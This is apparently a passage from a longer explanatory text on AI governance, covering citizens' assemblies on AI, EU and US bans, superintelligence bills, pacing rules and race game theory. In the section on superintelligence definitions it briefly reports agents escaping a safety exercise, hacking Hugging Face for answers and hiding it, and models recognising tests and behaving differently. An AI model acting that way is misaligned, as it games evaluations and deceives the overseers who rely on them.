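Rhodes was talking about a citizens' assembly, which is meant to avoid some of these problems. Organisers choose residents by lot, as courts choose juries, and ask them for recommendations on a public question. The residents hear evidence, discuss it for several days and then vote. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* cites the OECD's count of almost 600 such assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from abortion to city planning.

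Organisers usually draw lots in two steps, because they cannot force people to come. They first write to a large number of randomly chosen addresses, then draw the members from those who reply so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. This corrects for some differences between people who reply and people who don't, but not all, since people who give up three weekends to talk about AI probably care about it more than their neighbours do.

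In summer 2025, the council of Snohomish County, which is north of Seattle and has more than 800,000 residents, passed a resolution supporting an assembly on how the county should use AI. News reports about local officials using ChatGPT to answer emails and even draft policy had worried some councillors. A non-profit called Civic Genius ran the assembly over three weekends in May and June 2026. The organisers sent 15,000 letters to recruit 40 people, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*.

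KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes a group of 29 residents, including a retired engineer, a social worker and a police officer in training. Each received $500, and the organisers provided childcare. Some members wanted the county to use no AI at all, while a software engineer who used it every day hoped to make the county more efficient. The group questioned experts from universities, law and AI companies, and reviewed a list of AI tools the county had already bought, including licence-plate cameras and a program that suggests questions to 911 operators. One member asked why they were there if the county was already using these tools.

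They also acted out scenes, such as a caller reporting a heart attack to an AI operator that did not recognise how serious it was. Then they wrote proposals and argued about the details. One group wanted the county to drop any AI system with an error rate above 15 per cent, while others thought the limit should be closer to 5 per cent. Bachmann and colleagues suggest taking the median for questions like this.

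Proposals needed 80 per cent support in an anonymous vote to pass. The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions and staff to disclose when they used AI to answer residents' emails. They wanted a new oversight board of experts, residents and county employees to classify each system by risk. They also asked for legal recourse for people whose data leaks and, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, for staff training.

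A proposal that the county should not use AI to replace whole departments failed with 79 per cent support. If all 29 people voted, 23 supported it, and one more supporter would have been enough for it to pass.

The 80 per cent threshold makes such a small group more trustworthy than it might seem. If 45 per cent of residents support a proposal, a random group of 29 would contain a majority in favour about 29 per cent of the time, so a simple majority vote would often misrepresent the county. But if half the residents support it, the chance that at least 24 of 29 random people do is less than one in 3,000. So when 80 per cent of an assembly agrees, either most of the population already agreed or the discussion changed people's minds.

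Some people changed their minds. Hillary Moralez came hoping to stop everything, but by the end she could see the value of AI for translation. The software engineer said he had started to think about social effects he had not considered. A poll taken on the first morning would have missed these changes. It is hard to know whether the whole county would have changed its views in the same way after hearing the same speakers.

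Organisers who choose the speakers and topics have some of the power that the chair had in the voting cycle. Rhodes complained that the facilitators kept steering people away from the environmental effects of data centres. Civic Genius answered that it had to concentrate on what the county controlled directly. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations, which the organisers eventually agreed to print as an appendix. The assembly also didn't hear from any county employees, because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Several members felt that, as a result, they were writing rules for people they had never met.

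The county turned out to control data centres directly. In late June its council imposed an emergency moratorium of at least six months on building them (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). The assembly's advice had less effect. The council received the assembly's report on 8 July and recognised the members' work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Councillors had promised only to take the recommendations seriously and consider making them law.

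### Taiwan and the companies

Taiwan used a similar method nationally in 2024, and a law followed within months. Fraudsters were placing online adverts with AI-generated images of famous people. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, did not want the government to impose censorship. Tang has described how the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, and chose 447 people to represent the population. They met online in 44 groups of about ten. An AI system transcribed and summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet people to speak. An idea went forward only if everyone in the group could live with it, so, by Tang's account, the most drastic proposals did not get past the groups.

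In July that year Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that, among other things, requires large platforms to disclose who is behind their adverts. The assembly probably deserves some credit, though fraud was already a major political issue and parliament would likely have acted anyway. Fraud also suited an assembly because no participant favoured scams and the government had power over the platforms, whereas an assembly on whether to build superintelligence would have neither advantage.

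AI companies have held consultations too. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and later held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, gives these figures in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* and is disappointed with the results of such efforts. She advised OpenAI on a 2023 programme that funded ten teams to find ways of collecting public views, and says it never amounted to much given how many people OpenAI can reach. Anthropic's experiment with public principles made a research model less biased in some respects, but a small internal team wrote the new constitution that the company published for its models in January 2026, with help from a few outside experts and the model itself.

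No global assembly on AI has met yet. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that a permanent one was being set up, but it would start with climate change. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring assemblies into the United Nations' AI talks, sent its recommendations for the next round in July 2026. In September it was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

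### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore and Tang have wanted to change this for some time. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) published a first version of the idea in Fortune, titled *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had said development should slow down, Landemore and Tang (2026) proposed a citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. Its members would be drawn from the whole world, and it would be independent of the companies and national governments.

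They think that rivals would slow down together if each could trust the others to do the same. That trust requires someone to check what the companies are doing, and someone all sides believe to judge whether it is acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators see their systems much as employees do. But the companies engage those evaluators and write the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to be reassured. An assembly that represented humanity could be more credible.

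Landemore's article from the previous month describes how global deliberation might work in three stages. Companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should not do, and produce a draft statement within months. People would then discuss it with each other online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their results to a global assembly, which could approve, change or replace the earlier text. The United Nations would convene the global assembly.

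The United States and China have no obvious reason to accept the assembly's verdict. An assembly of 100 people that mirrored the world's population would have about four American and 17 Chinese members. American officials might ask whether the Chinese members were free to disagree with their government. Chinese officials might object that the assembly would have to rely on the companies' evaluators, who were mostly American or British. The organisers would also need Beijing's permission to recruit anyone in China, so the assembly would start out less independent of national governments than Landemore and Tang want.

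Nobody would have elected its members, either, and people who were not drawn by lot could fairly ask why these hundred should speak for them. Landemore admits that an online consultation of chatbot users would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the constitutions. But those constitutions already had courts and parliaments behind them that could later admit women, and a statement on AI would have no such institutions. The Snohomish assembly has a stronger claim to legitimacy, because an elected council asked for its advice and voters can remove the council.

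People without technical training can decide some questions about AI well. According to *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a citizens' assembly is well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept, and to judging afterwards whether officials and companies behaved properly. It is badly suited to finding out why an agent escaped from a test, which takes specialists, speed and sometimes secret information. It would also be too slow in an emergency, but it could agree in advance on what officials may do.

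On this view, "How fast should AI go?" is a poor question for an assembly because it mixes values with technical facts. A better one might be how large a risk of catastrophe people would accept to cure diseases ten years sooner. Specialists would then estimate which pace would keep the risk below that level. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that specialists cannot yet do this with much confidence, so whoever made the estimate would still have a lot of power.

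Assemblies are also slow compared with the pace of AI development. Snohomish County's took about a year from the council's resolution to the final report, even though it covered one county and a fairly narrow question. On the trend Faisal reported, the tasks agents can finish would become about ten times longer in that year. Landemore's first stage is meant to solve the problem of speed, and OpenAI had 900 million weekly users to ask by February 2026.

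The drawback of this speed is that the companies would collect and summarise the answers to questions about their own conduct. Their models would not summarise neutrally. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that some models gave more secular or more individualist answers than any society in the survey. She suggests using several models together, so that their disagreements are recorded, and later replacing the result with human deliberation. If the later stages never happened, people would be left with a statement about AI companies that the companies themselves had helped to write.

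A slower alternative would be to involve the public in work that is already under way. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes an option in which regional panels comment on scientific reports and send delegates to summits. This would be less impressive than a world assembly but much easier to start.

Even a perfectly representative assembly could not make anyone obey it. Landemore compares the text it would produce to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners invoke. She concedes that countries that signed the declaration violate it daily. She also suggests that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint research or chips. That threat might work on a small country, but it would be harder to use against the United States, which designs most of the leading AI chips. A coalition would need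 help from Taiwan, which makes the chips, and the Netherlands, which supplies the machines for making them. Both would be reluctant because they depend on American protection.

Norms sometimes matter without enforcement, and an assembly might give cautious politicians something to cite. It would probably most influence a government that was already inclined to slow down and wanted evidence that people in rival countries felt the same.

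### How much the answers bind anyone

Ovadya and colleagues offer a way to compare all these cases with their "Democracy Levels", which measure how much power an authority, such as a company or a council, has handed to a democratic process. They took the idea from the levels of automation in self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Cases |
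|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone | Most decisions to train or release a model |
| 1 | Gives advice when the authority asks for it | The Snohomish and Taiwanese assemblies, Meta's forums, Anthropic's public principles |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | None |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | Local bans and moratoriums on data centres |
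| 4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically when a set condition is met | Voter approval of large developments in Grove City |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | None |

National polls do not quite fit any of these levels. They inform officials, who did not ask for them and can ignore them, so power stays where it is at level 0. The non-binding ballot measures in Illinois belong at about level 1, as would the global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose, unless governments agreed beforehand to follow its decisions.

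The cases at levels 3 and 4 all concern land, power and water in individual communities. Voters there could make binding decisions because local governments already had authority over construction. No vote or assembly has yet had binding power over how fast a company develops its models.

A higher level is not automatically better, because binding an authority to a badly made decision could be worse than leaving it free. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether the people in a process are representative and well informed, and whether outsiders can check that the authority keeps its promises. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but it was not designed to represent users. The November ballots were binding and open to every voter, but nobody made sure that voters had heard both sides. The Snohomish assembly took great care over evidence but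 had no power.

Snohomish County could have reached level 2 fairly easily if its council had promised that each recommendation within its powers would take effect after, say, six months unless the council voted publicly to reject it and gave its reasons. Councillors would have kept the final say, much as Welsh public bodies do with the Future Generations Commissioner, but they could not have ignored the report. An AI company could make a similar promise about a model's default behaviour. Ovadya and colleagues point out that one company can use different levels for different decisions, so it could still decide on urgent security fixes alone.

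Ireland has gone further by combining a citizens' assembly with a referendum. The assembly's 99 members heard evidence on abortion over five weekends and recommended changing the constitution. After a parliamentary committee considered the recommendation, the government held a referendum in May 2018, and 66 per cent voted for the change. The assembly had time to study the question, and the referendum gave the result a public mandate that 99 people could not provide. A country could decide in the same way whether to allow mass biometric surveillance, or on what terms to license developers of general agents. It would still have to put the decision into law, and it could not bind developers in other countries.

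## Which AI systems have lawmakers banned or proposed to ban?

Legislators who want to ban certain AI systems have to define them, and the definition depends on why they object. Some people think certain systems are wrong to build even if they work, while others object that some work too badly to justify what they do to people.

### Systems that work and systems that don't

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made the moral argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. People confided in it even though it understood nothing, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists suggested that such programs could treat large numbers of patients. Weizenbaum found the idea obscene because he thought a therapist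 owes a patient respect and understanding, which no program can give. This objection would apply even if the patients got better.

Weizenbaum also opposed projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, unless they met a pressing need that nothing else could meet. His example was speech recognition, which he thought governments would use to listen in on people. His concern was reasonable, but speech recognition also gives deaf people live captions, a need he didn't account for. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent".

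Researchers can use their own judgment in applying Weizenbaum's rule, but a law has to specify which work computers may not do. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy but still let licensed therapists use it for paperwork. Its legislators were worried about bad advice as well as the absence of a human being, so better chatbots might weaken their case. Weizenbaum's objection would still stand, because it didn't depend on the quality of the advice.

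*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, argues against programs that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then decide how to treat that person, such as a program that tells a judge which defendants are likely to reoffend. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports and web pages, chose eight important examples and found the same faults in all of them.

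One fault is that an accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision. A court may correctly predict that a defendant will miss a hearing and jail them, when a text message reminder would have got them there. Developers also have to predict what they can measure, such as arrests rather than crimes, so a program may learn where the police patrol instead of where crimes happen. People's lives are hard to predict with any method, and a program trained in one city may do worse in another. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a program is not harmful before anyone uses it.

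Judges and employers also predict badly, so a program could still improve on them. But developers sell these programs as more accurate and fairer than people, so it seems reasonable to ask them to prove it. Because this argument depends on evidence, a legislature that accepts it should be willing to lift the ban if the evidence changes.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 lists the uses of AI that the European Union bans. Both kinds of objection motivated these bans. The first eight in the table took effect in February 2025, and the EU added the last two in 2026.

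| Banned practice | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people subliminally or deceptively | Applies only if it distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Same limit |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits | Applies only if they suffer in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did |
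| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality | Labelling or filtering data that somebody acquired lawfully |
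| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Generating or altering realistic intimate images of an identifiable person | Explicit consent |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | A "without right" defence under national law |

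People can recognise some of these systems much earlier than others. A company that sells emotion recognition to schools has to advertise it, so a regulator can object before the first sale. A company that scrapes images of faces knows what it is doing from the start, but outsiders may not. Clearview AI had collected about three billion images before The New York Times exposed it in January 2020. The ban on manipulative systems depends on significant harm, which may be hard to show until somebody has suffered it.

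The ban on predicting crime still lets police use a program to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime. Article 5 also doesn't ban most of the programs that Wang and colleagues criticise, including those that predict who will repay a loan or do well in a job. The Act classifies many of them as "high-risk", and its main duties for those systems don't apply until December 2027.

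Under the EU AI Act, police can use live face recognition only if national law allows it and a court or an independent authority approves. In an emergency, they can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. Looser rules apply to using face recognition on recorded footage. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It mostly regulates selling and using AI, so the bans in Article 5 rarely stop anyone from building a system in a laboratory.

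The ban on intimate images shows that the EU can act quickly. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act did not include it. The member states introduced it in March 2026, and the European Parliament put forward an equivalent (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The two institutions signed the law on 8 July (European Audiovisual Observatory, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026), and the ban took effect on 2 December. This took about nine months, compared with more than six and a half years for the high-risk rules. Hardly anyone defends these images in public, and legislators could add the ban to an Act that already had regulators and fines. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

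The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that the EU ban covers selling an AI system for making nudified images of people, selling one without reasonable safety measures against this, and using one to make such images. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out that the second part also applies to developers of general-purpose models. An app that promises to undress people is easy to recognise, but to judge a general image generator, a regulator has to test its safeguards, which might include "safe prompt design or abuse detection" (Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026)). Developers had to comply before they knew exactly what would count as reasonable, because the Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder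 utan samtycke från i dag* (2026)). The hardest case will probably be an open-weight image model whose users remove the safeguards.

### City bans on police facial recognition

San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in May 2019. Seven months later it had to amend the law, because city employees carried iPhones that unlocked when they recognised their owner's face. Somerville and Boston in Massachusetts, Oakland in California and several other cities also banned police use. Portland, Oregon, went further and banned private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public.

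Some bans on police use of facial recognition were later relaxed. New Orleans adopted one in December 2020 and loosened it in July 2022, while murders were rising, so that police could search for suspects in violent crimes. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's approval. A year later it let them use programs that scored at least 98 per cent for accuracy in federal tests. The accuracy requirement addresses concerns about errors, but not the objection to police being able to find anyone they choose.

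It is easy to tell whether a police search breaks such a ban, but often only the police know the search happened. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run at least five searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received automatic alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras for two years, although the city's relaxed law did not allow live tracking. To enforce its ban, a city needs records of every search, including those that others run for its police.

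### The Sanders and Casar bill

Legislators who want to ban superintelligence have to describe it before anyone has seen one, although plenty of people might notice one if it existed. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which two-thirds of American voters supported in a poll.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that the bill would ban building or deploying any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems that outperform people at thinking in most "domains or tasks". The second covers systems that could work out how to destroy humanity or take away its power, and then do it.

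The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. In an earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also propose a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

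The threshold for the pause is much easier to apply than the definition of superintelligence, because a developer can work out the size of a training run before starting it. A common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is again the number of adjustable values in the model and D the amount of training text, counted in word fragments. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from July 2024, had 405 billion adjustable values and learned from about 15.6 trillion fragments. That gives 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. The pause would therefore stop work on much more than the few most capable models. It could also miss a dangerous model that used less training and more computing time when answering.

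The pause has no end date. A Congress or president that disliked the department could leave its posts unfilled. Development would then stay paused or, more likely, legislators would face heavy pressure to repeal the law.

### A system that beats people at most tasks

Whether a system meets the definition of superintelligence might depend on whether officials count tasks or domains. For example, a system might be tested on ten tasks in each of ten domains, and beat people at every task in four domains and at four tasks in each of the other six. It would win 64 of the 100 tasks but a majority in only four of the ten domains, so it would be a superintelligence only if officials counted tasks. Since the definition includes the phrase "domains or tasks", a court would probably decide that either count is enough.

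The result also depends on who draws up the test. If officials left out three of the system's best domains, it would win 34 of the remaining 70 tasks and would no longer qualify. They would also have to choose which people to compare it with, because a model could easily outperform the average adult at most written tasks and still do worse than specialists at most of them.

Other bills define superintelligence differently. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill that would set up a federal testing programme and fine developers at least $1 million a day for breaking its rules. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can work alone for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and could modify itself to get around human control. A British bill introduced in September 2026 defines it by what a system could do to the state, rather than by how the system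 compares with people.

| Definition | Does it cover the system that wins 64 tasks? |
|---|---|
| Summary by Sanders and Casar, 3 September: matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks | Almost certainly |
| Their bill, 23 September: exceeds people in most domains or tasks | Yes by tasks, no by domains |
| S. 2938: also works alone for long periods and might modify itself to escape control | No, since it leads in only four domains |
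| British bill: could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the authorities | Depends on which tasks it wins |

The British approach seems closer to what people fear. A system that beat everyone at 90 harmless tasks would be less dangerous than one that beat them at only a few, if those few included breaking into computers and manipulating people. The second half of the Sanders and Casar definition would also cover the more dangerous system, but nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. Officials would have to infer this from smaller tests, and some models can recognise such tests and behave differently during them.

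Both definitions are also hard to apply before a system is built. Developers can predict a model's average error before training it but not exactly what it will be able to do, so a system could be confirmed as a superintelligence only after it existed. The sponsors seem to expect this, because under their summary the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

To catch such systems earlier, the bill lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar described a ban on systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because existing models can already deceive people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent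 AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they had done. A strict ban on systems that can deceive people would apply to those agents and probably to most chatbots.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September, and more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter supporting it (The Next Web's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026)). The government does not support the bill, and bills like this rarely become law without government support, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which is more detailed than the American summaries.

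ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* sets different rules for three groups of precursors to superintelligence. Suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and report their largest customers. Developers would have to take precautions against improving their models' ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology. Any attempt to have AI systems carry out AI research largely by themselves would be banned. Individuals could face life in prison for this or for developing a superintelligence, and companies could face fines of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

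This would tell developers much earlier whether their work is legal, but it would also forbid some useful work. Deliberately improving a model's ability to break into computers counts as helping to develop a superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. Under a literal reading, a researcher could go to prison for life for improving a tool that finds security flaws so that companies can fix them.

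The rule on automated research may be too weak in one respect. It applies only if no person has specified or approved the research goals and methods before each important stage. When the draft defines the four dangerous skills, it disregards human involvement that is only a formality, but it does not say the same about approving research. A developer might therefore comply by having an employee click "approve" on plans that nobody had time to read.

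Inspectors could test a system without its developer watching, which would make it harder to train a model to pass the tests. Ministers could order a developer to stop work for up to six months at a time if a dangerous skill was approaching a level that threatened national security, even if the developer had done nothing wrong. These powers would apply only to projects that do a substantial part of their work in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most of its main rivals are American.

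Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that every government should be able to agree on such a ban, because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. Governments would still have to agree on when a technology had become uncontrollable. In a House of Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker cited embryo research as a precedent. In 1984, a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos, long before anyone could keep them alive for 14 days, and the limit became law in 1990.

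The precedent shows that a country can forbid something before it is possible. But the embryo rule works partly because anyone in the laboratory can tell when 14 days have passed. For AI, the closest equivalents are a limit on training operations or a ban on building data centres, which neighbours can see. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres (Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). It would have been fairly easy to enforce, but it would have treated a data centre for medical research the same as one for training a superintelligence.

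### Rules about how developers work

Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposes a general pause and would regulate the steps developers take. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

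As a made-up example, suppose a developer uses each model to build the next and finishes one every four months. Without the rule, it would complete six in two years. A 60-day wait after each model would reduce that to four, and a 90-day wait to three. The real effect would be smaller, since the developer could keep working with its older models during each wait.

An inspector can check a date more easily than whether a model meets a definition of superintelligence, but somebody would still have to decide what "much stronger" means. If it meant a gain of ten points on Epoch AI's index, a developer could train a series of models four points apart and never have to wait. A better rule would compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait. Officials would also need to know what a company's models do internally, which is why the evaluators inside the company matter so much. METR's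 reviews of Anthropic have depended on what the company chose to share.

Members of Congress have been considering similar rules. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a draft that defines "frontier developers" and "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that would check them. Rules like these don't require anyone to recognise a superintelligence, but they also don't guarantee that nobody will build one, because a developer could complete every step and still be wrong about its model.

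### Autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act exempts military AI, which leaves weapons to international talks. Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without human intervention, under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons. Many governments favour an agreement that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used within the laws of war and require human control over the rest.

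The UN talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement, and military powers have the most to lose from one. In late 2025 more than 150 states backed a General Assembly resolution calling on negotiators to finish the work, but the United States and Russia voted against it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The negotiators were due to report to a review conference in November 2026, and as of early December there is no treaty.

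It would also be difficult to tell which weapons such a treaty covered. A drone that needs an operator's approval for every strike might be able to choose its own targets after a software update. An inspector could not see the difference from outside, and investigators might not find it in the wreckage. Inspectors could verify a ban on a type of missile by counting missiles, but to verify this treaty they would need access to software that armies keep secret.

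### The case against these laws

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and again described it as a race that the United States was winning. He also said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. This might confuse voters about what Sanders and Casar want to ban, though it would not change the definition in a bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

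David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In August he had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI". A waiting period that applied to everybody could help the current leaders stay ahead. But Anthropic is one of those leaders, so the wait would slow its own best models, and the government could block its training runs. It would be unusual for a company to seek that kind of power over itself just to keep competitors out. Sacks's charge is a good reason to examine who would write the tests and whom the rules would exempt. It doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary, and it hardly applies to Sanders and Casar, who want to stop the leading companies too.

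Other critics prefer oversight to a ban. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* argues that superintelligence is a growing body of knowledge, which a government can't outlaw any more than it can outlaw mathematics. That is true of the ideas, but training a leading model also takes a huge number of chips, which a government can count. The article recommends audits and incident reports. These would work well for faults that people can correct after finding them, but much less well for a system that nobody could switch off.

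Some people who share the sponsors' fears have been cautious about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Uncertainty about which systems the bill covers is a good reason for caution, since people could go to prison for guessing wrong. Legislators could reduce that uncertainty by attaching the prison terms to acts that a developer can recognise in advance, such as starting a large training run without approval. The definition of superintelligence would then be used to decide which runs get approval.

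Critics also call an American ban "unilateral disarmament", because developers in other countries could keep working. The bill would require the new department to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the American pause would begin before any existed. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

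## Can a decision to slow down or stop hold among rivals?

People who oppose an American pause without an international agreement expect Chinese developers to use the time to overtake American ones. American companies worry about each other in the same way. A company that holds a model back for six months may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. Rivals can't simply agree to wait together, because competition law restricts agreements to hold back what they sell. Dario Amodei of Anthropic acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. President Trump has refused to slow the companies down, partly because he fears losing the American lead over China.

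Landemore and Tang see this as a race between companies inside a race between countries. The race between countries gives companies their best excuse for racing each other, because they can tell legislators that any binding rule would help China. The race between companies also keeps the countries racing, because Chinese leaders have little reason to trust an American promise to slow down while American companies keep releasing stronger models.

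### Two games

Suppose that two rivals, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to race or to pace, meaning to develop AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. With invented numbers, this is how much each choice is worth to the player who makes it:

| | If the rival paces | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in the first game | 5 | 2 |
| Race, in the second game | 3 | 2 |

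In the first game, each player does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival paces, racing gets a player 5 and pacing gets it 4. If the rival races, racing gets it 2 and pacing gets it 0. Both players therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to pace don't help, because each player would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

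In the second game, the better choice depends on the rival. If p is the chance that the rival paces, pacing is better on average when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which is true when p is more than two thirds. This game is a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller meal and a certain one. Nobody prefers the hare. A hunter goes after it only for fear that somebody else will.

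Landemore and Tang argue that both AI races are stag hunts. They say a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because an unsafe system might ruin everyone, including the leader. If that is right, the rivals need good reason to believe that the others are slowing down too, but they don't need a world government to force them to slow down.

Whether the stag hunt is the right model depends largely on how dangerous the players think AI is. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 if all goes well and nothing if it ends in catastrophe. A player who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent values racing alone at 3, as in the stag hunt. A player who puts it below 20 per cent values racing alone at more than 4, and so faces a prisoner's dilemma. One such player is enough to prevent cooperation, because it will race whatever the others do, and once they know this, they do better by racing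 too.

There are other reasons to suspect a prisoner's dilemma. A company that comes first keeps most of the profit but bears only part of any damage. AI that speeds up AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, which would make winning worth far more than 5. Governments may fear that a rival with such a lead could dictate terms to them, as Perry did to Japan with his warships.

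Even in a true stag hunt, cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows. If a company has five rivals that decide independently, and it needs all of them to slow down, each must be about 92 per cent likely to do so to give a two-thirds chance that all five will. A national law would help a great deal because it would bind every company in the country at once, so that only the conduct of other countries would remain in doubt.

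### What the players did in 2026

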